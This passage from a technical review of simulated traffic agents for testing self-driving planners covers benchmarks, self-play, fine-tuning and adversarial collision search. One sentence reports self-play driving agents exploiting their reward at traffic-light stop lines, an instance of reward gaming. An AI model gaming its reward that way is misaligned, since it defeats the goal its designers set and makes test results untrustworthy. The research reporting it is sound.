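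ReactSim-Bench (June 2026) measures how well traffic agents cope with this. Each of its 2,636 nuPlan scenes lasts nine seconds, one of history and eight of simulation. To find departures from the log, Zhang and colleagues first selected scenes with other vehicles close to the recording car. They ran a pretrained planner 16 times in each scene, without its route instructions and with added randomness, so that it would try other turns, lanes and speeds. Automatic rules removed paths that

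- stayed too close to the log
- left the road or broke physical limits
- put too little pressure on nearby traffic
- ran into stationary or slow vehicles

People then checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene, and only if the other vehicles could avoid the conflict by driving reasonably. In 937 scenes, the tested vehicle keeps roughly to its recorded path but changes its timing. In 900 it shifts sideways, for instance by changing lane, and in 799 it takes a different direction.

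The tested vehicle follows its new path whatever happens, so only the traffic agents can avoid a collision. The main score is the number of agents per scene that collide with the tested vehicle and are at fault. An agent is at fault if its front bumper hits the tested vehicle, if the tested vehicle was standing still, or if the agent had already left the road. It is not at fault if it was standing still or if the tested vehicle was behind it. A program can apply this rule to thousands of scenes, but the rule assigns blame crudely. If the tested vehicle cuts in two metres ahead of the van and the van runs into it, the van is at fault. Only the manual check guards against conflicts that no driver could have avoided.

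Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the same 642,640 nuPlan scenes and let each update its predictions twice a second. They also ran each model on the test scenes as in Waymo's contest, with the model moving every vehicle.

| Traffic agents | At-fault collisions per scene, model moves everyone | At-fault collisions per scene, tested vehicle departs from log | Average distance from log when model moves everyone (m) |
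|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.9829 | – |
| CTG (diffusion) | 0.2527 | 0.6195 | 1.94 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.0819 | 0.2276 | 1.16 |
| MTR (regression) | 0.0781 | 0.1457 | 2.55 |
| SMART (tokens) | 0.0125 | 0.1419 | 0.80 |
| CATK (SMART with further training) | 0.0095 | 0.1426 | 0.80 |
| TrajTok (tokens, new vocabulary) | 0.0099 | 0.1407 | 0.83 |

SMART avoids 86% of the collisions that log replay produces, so learned agents do react to the tested vehicle. But its collision rate rises from one in 80 scenes when it moves every vehicle to one in seven when it doesn't control the tested vehicle. Unfamiliar situations explain only part of this increase. A model that moves both vehicles in a conflict can also coordinate them, or avoid the conflict altogether by keeping the tested vehicle close to its logged trajectory. The table also has no human drivers for comparison, so it doesn't show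 how many of the remaining collisions a person would have avoided.

In one scene, the tested vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than in the log. When CTG controls the car behind, that car stays close to its recorded path and hits the tested vehicle. With CATK, the car slows down, but too little. With TrajTok, it brakes in time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic traffic models do not necessarily react better. In their clearest example, MTR strays further from the log than CTG and moves less realistically, but has less than a quarter as many collisions when the tested vehicle departs from the log. They also note that CATK is more realistic than SMART but reacts slightly worse. This is weak evidence, because the gap is about two collisions in 2,636 scenes. Realism is still relevant, since the three token models are the most realistic and have the three lowest collision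 counts. But MTR's average distance from the log is three times SMART's, and it has only about ten more collisions than SMART in the whole test.

Simulated agents can also collide rarely and still drive unrealistically. SMART's agents accelerated or braked harder than 6 m/s², the limit Zhang and colleagues set for feasible movement, in 9.74% of steps, compared with 0.16% under log replay. They may have avoided some collisions only by making such movements. Revising predictions more often generally improved reactions, because the agents had more recent information about where the tested vehicle was going, but it did not help every model.

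The vehicle in ReactSim-Bench never reacts, so a test with a working planner is a useful complement. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) presents a diffusion traffic model that also uses forecasts of laser-scanner data. In nuPlan, a separate planner drove the tested vehicle while AutoWorld moved the other road users. The collision rate between the tested vehicle and other road users was 10.48% with a rule-based planner and 13.05% with a learned one. When Nexus, an earlier diffusion model, controlled the traffic, the rates were 34.51% and 38.29%.

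These rates don't show who was at fault. The learned planner may have caused some of the extra collisions itself, because its method had a collision rate of 33.68% when Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used it to move all the traffic. The clearest sign of distribution shift is the time vehicles spent off the road, which rose from 5.93% when AutoWorld moved every vehicle to 12.69% and 13.25% with an outside planner. Agents may be leaving the road to avoid a vehicle they failed to anticipate, which wouldn't show up in a collision count.

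### Scenes made dangerous on purpose

In a stress test, the developer deliberately moves the scene away from the training data. For example, a van might speed up just as the tested vehicle commits to a turn. A cyclist behind the van then has to respond to behavior that almost no van in the data showed, and the model controlling the cyclist has been trained on hardly any examples of such a situation.

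*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect by training MTR on the safer 80% of about 170,000 recorded Waymo scenes and testing it on the most dangerous 20%. It scored the scenes by measures such as time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash. Some scenes look safe only because somebody braked early, so it also calculated what would have happened if a road user had carried on along its lane at constant speed, like a distracted driver.

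MTR's predicted paths collided with the recorded paths of other road users more than twice as often in the dangerous scenes, 0.100 times per path compared with 0.044. But the predictions' average distance from the recorded path rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 metres. An error of that size, harmless on an empty road, can cause a collision in a narrow gap, so tighter spacing could explain most of the increase in collisions.

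Another result from Stoler and colleagues makes it doubtful that unfamiliarity was the cause. They also trained MTR on a random selection of scenes, dangerous ones included, and it had a collision rate of 0.061 on a random test set. Weighting the two rates from the safety split by their shares of the data gives

$$0.8\times0.044+0.2\times0.100\approx0.055$$

The model that had never trained on the dangerous scenes did no worse overall than the one that had. This comparison is rough, because the published rates are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but it suggests that these scenes are inherently harder and that MTR would predict them only slightly better after training on similar ones.

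*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with five models on about 45,000 scenes, holding back the 15% that were most dangerous for the recording car. The average prediction error rose by 14% and the collision rate by 26%, while a random split changed both by less than 1%. MTR, which has 27 million parameters, predicted paths more accurately than a tiny model that received no map and no information about other road users, but its predicted paths led to collisions more often.

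*SAIL* (2026) ranks scenes by collision risk and finds that prediction error mostly rises with risk. But one and two seconds ahead, the error was slightly lower for the riskiest 1% of scenes than for the riskiest 2%, probably because the top group includes cars that follow each other closely at a steady speed, which is dangerous but easy to predict.

All these scenes come from ordinary driving data. An adversary takes the traffic much further from the recordings than the riskiest fifth of a Waymo dataset does. Errors are probably larger with an adversary, but experiments on recorded scenes can't show how much larger.

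### Too few crashes and too many

Motion predictors collide frequently in the experiments above, but as the previous section argued, they produce too few of the kinds of crashes human drivers have, which may begin with a glance at a phone or a misjudged gap. The models' collisions may instead begin with a ten-centimetre drift, or with a van that keeps to its recorded path after the car ahead has left its own.

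At the highest human crash rate estimated earlier, a driver crashes in about one of every 1.3 million eight-second rollouts. Vehicles controlled by SMART hit the tested vehicle in about one of every 80 scenes, roughly 16,000 times as often, even when SMART controlled every vehicle. The scenes were chosen for close encounters, but even if that made them 100 times as dangerous as average driving, SMART's collision rate would still be about 160 times too high.

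Even if SMART had learned human crashes at exactly their true frequency, we would expect only 0.002 of them in the 2,636 scenes, assuming average risk. SMART produced about 33 collisions, so practically every collision in a test of this size would still be a model error. A developer could reduce these errors until the total matched the human crash rate and still have hardly any human-like crashes. Yan and colleagues' roundabout model, which had an inflated crash rate, had the same fault.

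ReactSim-Bench and *AutoWorld* measure the excess collisions directly, but neither study sorts its collisions by cause. The shortage of human crashes is therefore inferred from how rare they are in the data and from what training and decoding discard. The rule for fault can't separate the causes either, because a van whose driver looked away and a van that drifted through model error both hit the tested vehicle with the front bumper.

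Some remedies make realistic crashes even rarer. *Apollo World* describes a check that examines every predicted movement for collisions before the simulator carries it out. If a movement fails the check, a conventional planner takes over and looks for a safer one. This is a sensible way to keep a long simulated journey going, and developers can switch the check off to measure the model alone. But while it is on, it removes realistic driving errors, such as a failure to brake, along with model errors, such as a drift into the next lane.

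A low collision count on logged scenes is therefore weak evidence of safety. Log replay is the extreme case, since its agents look safe only until the tested vehicle deviates from the recorded drive. SMART's low collision count when it controls every vehicle has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

A low collision count doesn't show that traffic agents are realistic either, since real drivers do crash. Collisions can even fall while predictions get worse. In another test, Navarro and colleagues took the scenes with the most bystanders (road users that had no influence on the recording car) and removed those bystanders. The collision rate fell by 22%, while the average prediction error rose by 24%.

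### Are overlaps in the recordings real crashes?

Automated checks flag collisions even in the recorded logs. In the dangerous scenes that Stoler and colleagues selected, recorded paths overlapped with other road users 0.017 times per path, compared with 0.005 in the other scenes. If these overlaps were real crashes, the logs would be a far better source of human crashes than they seem.

These overlaps are almost certainly not real crashes. In the random split, the rate was about 0.008 per path. Even with only one such path in each of the 170,000 scenes, that would mean about 1,360 crashes, whereas the crash rates in the previous section imply at most about five among all road users in the whole Waymo dataset. The rise from 0.005 to 0.017 has two simple explanations. Boxes that are slightly too large or out of place overlap more easily when vehicles are close together. Stoler and colleagues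 also counted overlaps as a sign of danger when they scored the scenes, so scenes with faulty labels were more likely to end up in the dangerous group.

Other measurements in the data are wrong too. *trajdata* (Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared eight datasets and found speeds in the Waymo data above 60 m/s (about 134 mph) for pedestrians and bicycles as well as vehicles. Labelling by hand might not help, because Ettinger and colleagues found that Waymo's automatic boxes were about as accurate as human labellers' boxes.

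Sometimes the error is in the collision check rather than the label. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) examines a common check that divides the road into a grid and reports a collision when two objects occupy the same cell. The check flagged about 2% of the recording car's paths, although that car hit nothing. With cells 0.6 metres wide, it flagged 4.8% of the training data. In one example, half-metre cells produced a false collision that 0.1-metre cells did not.

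Because of these errors, a collision rate no higher than that of log replay is weak evidence about how agents drive. In ReactSim-Bench, road users under log replay overlapped with others 2.25% of the time, and SMART's agents did so 2.23% of the time. Most of the log replay overlaps probably come from faulty boxes, though a few may involve the tested vehicle on its altered path, since the published method doesn't clearly exclude it. SMART's nearly identical rate therefore doesn't show whether its agents drive safely or dangerously, and some of their overlaps may be labelling errors that the model learned to reproduce.

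## The case for repairing the traffic model first

If a simulated van drifts into the tested vehicle, engineers learn about the van's model but nothing about the vehicle's planner. Some researchers therefore want to make traffic agents reliable before using them to provoke crashes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) defines a reliable agent as one that consistently behaves as its designer intended. By that standard, unreliable agents crash too seldom in stress tests and too often in ordinary traffic.

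Suppose a planner's fault leads to a collision in 10 of 10,000 simulated left turns, and errors by the traffic agents cause another 400. The 400 is illustrative, but Cornelisse and colleagues put the collision rate of the best entries in Waymo's 2024 realism contest at about 4%. An engineer who opens one of the 410 collision recordings at random has a 2.4% chance of finding the planner's fault. If repairs cut the collisions caused by agents' errors to 44, that chance rises to 19%. Searching for collisions doesn't avoid the problem, because the most probable collisions in an unrepaired model are mostly errors, and a search is likely to find those first.

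### Training on the model's own rollouts

An early repair was to train the model inside the simulation. Suo, Regalado and colleagues (2021), in *TrafficSim*, let their model move every vehicle for 12 seconds in half-second steps and computed a loss at each step. Every new position was a differentiable function of the model's earlier outputs, so the gradient could run back through the whole rollout and link an early swerve to a later collision. The loss had two parts:

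$$L=\sum_t \lambda(t)\,L^t_{\text{imitation}}+\bigl(1-\lambda(t)\bigr)L^t_{\text{collision}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ falls during the rollout, so imitation matters more at the start and the collision penalty matters more as the simulated scene moves away from the log. To compute the penalty, Suo and colleagues cover each vehicle with five circles. If the nearest circles of two vehicles have radii $r_i$ and $r_j$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, the penalty for an overlap is $1-d/(r_i+r_j)$.

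When Suo and colleagues trained their traffic model the ordinary way and had it plan one step ahead, 5.92% of road users collided. Training on rollouts cut that to 1.28%, planning ten steps ahead cut it to 0.60%, and adding a collision penalty cut it to 0.50%. Most of the improvement came before the penalty, although few collisions were left to remove by the time it was added.

Rollouts that leave the log behind are harder to learn from. If the recorded van turned left and the simulated one goes straight on, the log no longer shows what the simulated van should do next, and training it to return would teach it to cut across the junction. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, keep the rollouts close enough to the log for its guidance to remain valid. Their method, CAT-K (closest among top K), starts with a SMART model that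 has finished ordinary training. At each step, and for each road user, it

1. lists the $K$ tokens that the model considers most probable
2. carries out the one that ends nearest the next logged position
3. stores as the correct answer the token, out of the whole vocabulary, that would have ended nearest

In symbols, the token carried out, $c_t$, and the correct answer, $\hat c_t$, are

$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\in\text{top }K} d\bigl(f(s_t,x_c),\hat s_{t+1}\bigr)\qquad \hat c_t=\arg\min_{c\in V} d\bigl(f(s_t,x_c),\hat s_{t+1}\bigr)$$

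where $s_t$ is the simulated state, $f(s_t,x_c)$ the state that token $c$ leads to, $\hat s_{t+1}$ the next logged state, $d$ a distance and $V$ the vocabulary. After the rollout, training makes the correct answers more probable in the situations that the model reached.

Suppose the recorded van moves 4.2 metres every half second, and the model's three most probable tokens move it 4.5, 5 and 3.5 metres. With $K=3$, the van takes the 4.5-metre token, the closest of the three to the log, and ends 0.3 metres too far forward. The next logged position is now 3.9 metres away, so the training target is the token closest to 3.9 metres. The model thus learns to recover from its own error without an expert's correction. With $K=1$ the rollout would always follow the most probable token, and with $K$ equal to the size of the vocabulary it would follow the log, which is ordinary imitation.

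With CAT-K, a SMART model with 7 million parameters outperformed one with 102 million in Waymo's contest. Zhang and colleagues also applied CAT-K to a planner, where it reduced collisions by 25.7% and driving off the road by 33.9%. However, in ReactSim-Bench, CAT-K did not improve reactions to a tested vehicle that departs from the log.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *ForSim* that CAT-K trains on only one kind of behaviour per rollout. They simulate each path a vehicle might take as a separate branch, and at every step choose the new prediction closest to the path that began the branch. They argue that if each branch followed the most probable prediction instead, the branches would merge into the dominant behaviour. That would remove the unusual branches, which are the ones a stress test needs.

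### Using the realism score as a reward

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLFTSim* that once a simulated driver is in danger, abruptly returning to a recorded path may not be the most natural next move. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Their reward is Waymo's realism score.

That score rates a set of 32 rollouts with a single number, which doesn't show which of them were realistic. Ahmadi and colleagues leave out one rollout at a time. If $S_{-i}$ is the score of the set without rollout $i$, that rollout's reward is

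$$R_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{-j}-S_{-i}$$

Suppose there are four rollouts, the number used in training, and the score is 0.76 without the first, 0.78 without the second or third, and 0.80 without the fourth. Each rollout's reward is the average of these scores, 0.78, minus the score without that rollout, so the rewards are +0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02. The score is lowest without the first rollout, so training makes that rollout's movements more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps training stable. Scoring each rollout alone would be simpler, but the variance of that reward stays roughly constant as the number of rollouts, $N$, grows, while the variance of the leave-one-out reward falls as $1/N^2$.

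Ahmadi and colleagues compare their model with other entries on the contest's private test scenes, using the 2025 weights for all of them:

| Model | Realism | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 | 0.8129 | 0.9210 |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 | 0.8116 | 0.9231 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7856 | 0.8106 | 0.9205 |
| SMART, retrained | 0.7824 | 0.8089 | 0.9180 |
| VBD | 0.7375 | 0.7819 | 0.8636 |

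The interaction score combines distance to other road users, time to collision and collisions. Ahmadi and colleagues list collision rates only for their own validation runs, where fine-tuning reduced collisions from 5.67% to 4.53% and raised realism from 0.777 to 0.782. A perfect copy of the log would score 0.829. The three leading models score within about 0.001 of one another while collisions remain far more common than in real traffic, so the contest is no longer much help in deciding which of them is safer to build a test on. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that the scores may be levelling off partly because of faults in the metric.

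### Learning by driving against copies

A model trained on logs sees few of the conflicts that bad driving creates. In self-play, agents learn by trial and error among copies of themselves, so their own early mistakes supply plenty of conflicts. Cornelisse and colleagues put up to 64 vehicles at their logged starting positions and gave each one a goal, the place its recorded driver reached within nine seconds. A single small network of about 50,000 parameters drives them all. Each vehicle receives only its surroundings within 50 metres, with no history, and chooses among 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles. The reward is

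$$r=\mathbb 1[\text{goal}]-0.75\,\mathbb 1[\text{collision}]-0.75\,\mathbb 1[\text{off road}]$$

where each $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The vehicles begin by driving at random. After two billion steps, about a day on one graphics processor, 0.44% of them collided and 0.31% left the road in 10,000 new scenes. The best contest entries of 2024 had rates of about 4% and 1–2%.

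The setup makes those figures look somewhat better than they are. It has no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Many of the vehicles start beside their goals and hardly need to move. When these are excluded, collisions rise to 0.5% and driving off the road to 0.6%. Vehicles also disappear on reaching their goals, and *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) observes that this makes each scene emptier and easier as it goes on. Even so, the agents crash about once every 10 kilometres. A person crashing at the highest human rate given earlier, 14 per million miles, would drive roughly 11,000 times as far between crashes.

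Unfamiliar situations remain a weakness for driving agents trained by self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues found that 15% of the scenes with the worst collision rates were at roundabouts. When they placed goals behind the vehicles in 13 scenes, only 53.5% of the vehicles reached them. Fifteen minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes raised this to 100%. This shows that self-play can add a missing behaviour quickly, but not whether the behaviour carries over to other streets.

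Self-play can also teach reactions that the logs hardly contain. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), when a car ahead braked to a stop, a planner trained by self-play slowed down and then steered around it. A planner trained by imitation never learned to do this, because the moments before such a stop are rare in the data. The paper also reports a gain of 14.6 points over imitation on an external driving benchmark. This is evidence about planners, but a simulated van needs the same skill when the tested vehicle stops in front of it.

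With enough computing power, self-play can nearly eliminate the collisions. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple that generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. After 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play, with no human driving to imitate, its agents averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. At 25 mph, that would be about 3.8 million miles, nearly four times the distance for a human driver who crashes once per million miles. Cornelisse and colleagues give a lower figure for the same agents, between 100,000 and a million kilometres.

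### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Agents that avoid collisions don't necessarily drive like people. They may accelerate hard to collect the reward sooner, or develop conventions that no human driver shares. On Waymo's realism score, Cornelisse and colleagues' agents reached 0.629, compared with 0.720 for the diffusion model VBD, even though the agents were given each recorded driver's final position.

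A small amount of human driving data can help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports that agents trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests among IDM vehicles. With half an hour of human demonstrations the rate was 16.8%, but with three hours it was 21.8%.

Chang and colleagues use a model of human driving in place of the demonstrations. Their method, SPACeR, trains agents by self-play but penalises them for departing from a reference model, a SMART model fine-tuned with CAT-K. Training maximises

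$$L_{\text{task}}-\beta\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual self-play objective, $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the agent's probability of action $a$ given its own limited view $o$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ is the reference model's probability given the whole scene $s$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding each action by its log-probability under the reference model. Used without the penalty, that reward made the agents less varied and gave a realism score of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for the penalty.

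| Agents, as tested by Chang and colleagues | Realism | Collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| SMART | 0.720 | 17% | 13% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.766 | 6% | 9% |

The penalty made the agents more realistic and left their collision rate almost unchanged. Agents trained by self-play alone collided far more often here than in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment, so the setup details evidently matter as much as the choice of method. SPACeR's networks are about one-fiftieth the size of the CAT-K model and simulate roughly ten times as many scenes per second.

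Chang and colleagues also scored 38 planners in three kinds of traffic: log replay, CAT-K agents and SPACeR agents. Scores with SPACeR agents correlated less with log-replay scores than scores with CAT-K agents did, which they interpret as a sign that SPACeR agents react more realistically. This is weak evidence, because random errors in the agents would also lower the correlation. Comparing the planners' rankings with their performance on real roads would be a much better test.

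### Whether the repairs remove the crashes a test needs

All these methods tend to make crashes rarer, but a stress test needs crashes. Self-play applies the same 0.75 penalty to a collision whether the van drifted because of a modelling error or misjudged a gap as a person might, so training discourages both. CAT-K's training targets come from logs that contain almost no crashes. Even rewarding realism reduced collisions to 4.53% in Ahmadi and colleagues' experiments, practically the same as the 4.51% they got with a reward that punished only collisions and leaving the road.

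SPACeR's penalty does not preserve rare behaviour either. Suppose the reference model gives a reckless swerve a probability of one in a million. Before multiplying by $\beta$, the penalty is about 0.000001 for an agent that never swerves and about 0.08 for one that swerves 1% of the time. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to stop the agent from losing the swerve, and it discourages the agent from swerving often enough for a test.

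Defenders of repair can answer that it would remove few human-like crashes, since models trained on logs produce hardly any. This is a good answer for crashes but a weaker one for risky driving that usually ends safely, such as turning through a short gap. The logs contain some of that driving, and a strong collision penalty could stop the model from reproducing it.

A more ambitious reply is to put the recklessness back deliberately. A developer would first train competent agents, then make one of them take more risks while the rest drive normally, so that the cause of a resulting crash is known. Changing the reward is one way to do it. Suppose reaching the goal now is worth 1 to the van, and reaching it after waiting two seconds for the turning car is worth 0.82. If going now carries a crash probability $q$ and a crash costs $w$, the van does better by going whenever

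$$1-wq>0.82,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{0.18}{w}$$

With $w=9$ the van accepts a 2% risk of crashing, with $w=0.75$ a 24% risk, and with $w=0.3$ a 60% risk. A network that receives $w$ as an input during training could learn the whole range of driving behavior, from timid to reckless.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Cornelisse and colleagues found that vehicles with distant goals tried to squeeze past others to arrive within the nine seconds, and had more collisions as a result. The deadline made the risk worthwhile, even though nobody had told the vehicles to drive recklessly. In a more direct test, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with rewards that varied between agents. The agents showed the different driving styles that the rewards were meant to produce, but they also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward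 at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other vehicles to make way. A test built on these agents would mix intended recklessness with the kind of model error that repair was supposed to remove.

Developers can also ask for a particular manoeuvre. Ahmadi and colleagues trained a version of their model to accept a destination for each vehicle, and tested it on destinations the recorded driver had not chosen, such as a left turn instead of driving straight on. The best version passed through the destination in 75% of cases, compared with 43% for the original SMART model. The realism score fell only from 0.783 to 0.778. A developer could use this to send the van across the tested vehicle's path, though the van wouldn't necessarily drive there as a reckless person would.

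Cornelisse and colleagues say that developers can tune self-play agents to a chosen collision rate, but report no experiment that does so. Matching a rate would also be easier than showing that the tuned agents are reckless in the way human drivers are. That would require comparing the agents with recorded near misses, including the gaps drivers accept and how late they brake.

Rewards can make a driver willing to take risks, but many crashes begin with a risk the driver never noticed. To represent a van driver who is looking at a phone, a developer would have to change what the agent perceives, for instance by hiding the turning car from it for two seconds. In self-play this would be a small change, because each agent already has its own limited view of the scene.

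## The case for searching a learned model for collisions

A simulator that samples from an ordinary motion predictor will hardly ever produce a crash, but the predictor has still learned a good deal about how vehicles move, such as how hard a van usually brakes and how widely it swings in a turn. Some researchers therefore keep the ordinary model and search it for plausible motion that makes the planner fail.

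Bayes' rule gives the general form of the idea. If $\tau$ is the van's path,

$$P(\tau\mid\text{crash})\propto P(\tau)\,P(\text{crash}\mid\tau)$$

Sampling draws paths according to $P(\tau)$ alone, so nearly every sample is harmless. A search looks for the most probable path among those that end in a crash. Guided diffusion is similar, but it favors such paths while the model generates the scene. A crash found by search shows that the planner can fail, but not how often it would.

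Researchers have run collision searches on the compressed code from which a model generates a scene, on the model's weights, and on the list of candidate paths it proposes.

### Searching the code behind a scene

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, and *Learning from Risk* (2025) still builds on its traffic model. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder compresses each vehicle's recorded future into 32 numbers, together called $z$, and a decoder turns them back into motion. Another network, the prior, learns to predict a bell curve of likely values for each number from only the map and the past two seconds. The decoder outputs accelerations, and a formula for a car's steering geometry converts them into positions, so no vehicle can slide sideways.

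With ten vehicles around the tested vehicle, a search has 320 numbers to adjust. It starts from the numbers that reproduce a recorded scene and changes them in 200 small steps. At each step the decoder produces the traffic, the planner drives through it, and the program moves the numbers in the direction that lowers a loss. The part of the loss that draws vehicles towards a collision is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{i,t}\delta_t^i\,\lVert y_t^i-\hat y_t\rVert^2,\qquad \delta_t^i=\frac{e^{-\lVert y_t^i-\hat y_t\rVert}}{\sum_{j,s}e^{-\lVert y_s^j-\hat y_s\rVert}}$$

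where $y_t^i$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at time $t$ and $\hat y_t$ that of the tested vehicle. The weights $\delta$ add up to 1 and are largest for the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. Suppose the van comes within 2 metres of the turning car at one moment, another car comes within 6 metres, and nothing else matters. The van's weight is $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+e^{-6})\approx0.98$, so the search concentrates on the van although nobody named it as the adversary. Vehicles behind the tested vehicle get a weight of zero, which discourages deliberate rear-end collisions.

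To know which way to move the numbers, the program needs derivatives of the tested vehicle's path, and most planners can't supply them. Rempe and colleagues therefore give the tested vehicle 32 numbers of its own, $z^{\text{plan}}$, inside the traffic model. They keep adjusting these so that the decoded path $\hat Y$ stays close to the path $Y$ that the real planner drives:

$$\min_{z^{\text{plan}}}\ \lVert\hat Y-Y\rVert^2-\alpha\log p(z^{\text{plan}}\mid\text{past, map})$$

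The search takes derivatives through this stand-in, so the planner itself can remain a black box. With a rule-based planner, the stand-in ended up 1.23 metres from the real path on average, a little under a third of a car's length.

A plausibility term keeps the rest of the traffic ordinary:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\gamma^i\log p(z^i\mid\text{past, map}),\qquad\gamma^i=1-\sum_t\delta_t^i$$

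Other terms keep the scene close to the recorded one and penalise vehicles that hit each other or leave the road. The factor $\gamma$ largely exempts the adversary from the plausibility term. Rempe and colleagues added it because vehicles had difficulty hitting the planner when the term was strong, which they attributed to the lack of collisions in the training data. In the version they ran, the term's weight is up to 200 times smaller for the adversary than for a distant vehicle.

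This sits awkwardly with the method's main claim, that the model keeps its crashes plausible, but one of the paper's experiments suggests that the exemption could be dropped. With the pull towards the recorded scene switched off, 34.6% of searches ended in a collision with the exemption and 30.5% without it. The adversary's negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable motion, averaged 611.6 with the exemption and 110.4 without it. Holding the adversary to the same standard as the other agents would therefore produce about one-eighth fewer crashes, but much more probable ones.

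### Discarding crashes that nobody could avoid

A collision says little about a planner if several cars have boxed in the tested vehicle. After each successful search, Rempe and colleagues run another with the aim reversed. It adjusts the other vehicles' numbers only to keep them on their dangerous paths, which could otherwise shift as the tested vehicle's path changes. For the tested vehicle, it looks for a probable path that hits nothing and stays on the road:

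$$\min_{z^{\text{plan}}}\ -w\log p(z^{\text{plan}}\mid\text{past, map})+L_{\text{coll}}$$

Here $L_{\text{coll}}$ penalises collisions and leaving the road, and $w$ is a small weight. The search covers eight seconds, two more than the generated scene, so that the escape path doesn't end just before an unavoidable crash. If the search finds no escape path, the scene is discarded.

STRIVE was tested with two planners on 1,200 eight-second scenes from nuScenes. A quick filter removed scenes in which no vehicle was likely to come close enough to collide with the planner's car, leaving fewer than 500. The replay planner repeats the recorded drive, while the rule-based planner revises its path five times a second but can't change lanes.

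| Planner | Traffic | Scenes with a collision | Collisions with an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | after search | 43.7% | 82.4% |
| Rule-based | as recorded | 1.2% | – |
| Rule-based | after search | 27.4% | 86.8% |

About 24% of the searches against the rule-based planner therefore produced a collision with a known escape.

The escape test makes errors in both directions. It uses the whole future, so it can find escapes that no planner would have reason to take. In one scene, its solution is not to enter the roundabout where the crash will happen. It also misses some escapes. Rempe and colleagues ran the rule-based planner with many different settings, and on average 11.8% of the settings avoided the collision in scenes where the test had found no escape. If those collisions had been unavoidable, the figure would have been zero. The average was 29.8% in scenes where the test had found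 an escape, so the test separates easier scenes from harder ones.

Newer methods apply the test during the search. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, train a network to estimate

$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is negative while the tested vehicle keeps a small gap to the adversary and positive once it doesn't, and $\pi$ is any way of driving the tested vehicle. If $V$ is positive, even the best driving from situation $s$ can't preserve the gap, and the search avoids moves that lead there. Without this rule, a learned planner avoided the collision in 52.7% of the generated scenes. With it, the planner avoided 86.5%, and the share of scenes that produced a collision with a replayed vehicle fell only from 82.7% to 76.1%. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) likewise keeps only adversary paths that leave the tested vehicle a way out.

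Rempe and colleagues measured what the learned traffic model adds by comparing STRIVE with a search that adjusts one vehicle's accelerations directly. In 139 scenes where both methods caused a collision with the replay planner, STRIVE's adversary accelerated about half as hard (0.98 m/s² against 2.00 m/s²) and left the road less often (in 10.8% of scenes against 16.5%). This is the best evidence for searching inside a model, because neither measurement depends on the model's own probabilities. It shows that the model makes the crashes less strange, but not that people crash this way.

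The crashes also helped repair the rule-based planner. Many were head-on collisions that it could have avoided only by changing lanes, which its designers already knew it could not do. They then gave the planner a separate group of settings for dangerous moments and trained a network to decide when to use them. The collision rate in new generated scenes fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, while the rate in ordinary scenes stayed at 4.6%.

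### Searching the weights

Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, change the predictor rather than the scene's code. They alter the weights of a trained model such as MTR very slightly and let the altered model drive the adversary. They accept its predictions as realistic if the change hardly raises the training loss, because the model would then still predict everyday traffic almost as well as before.

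Recomputing the loss on all the data after every change would take far too long, so they estimate it with the Laplace approximation. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ from the trained weights $\theta^*$,

$$\ell(\theta^*+\Delta\theta)\approx\ell(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{T}H\,\Delta\theta$$

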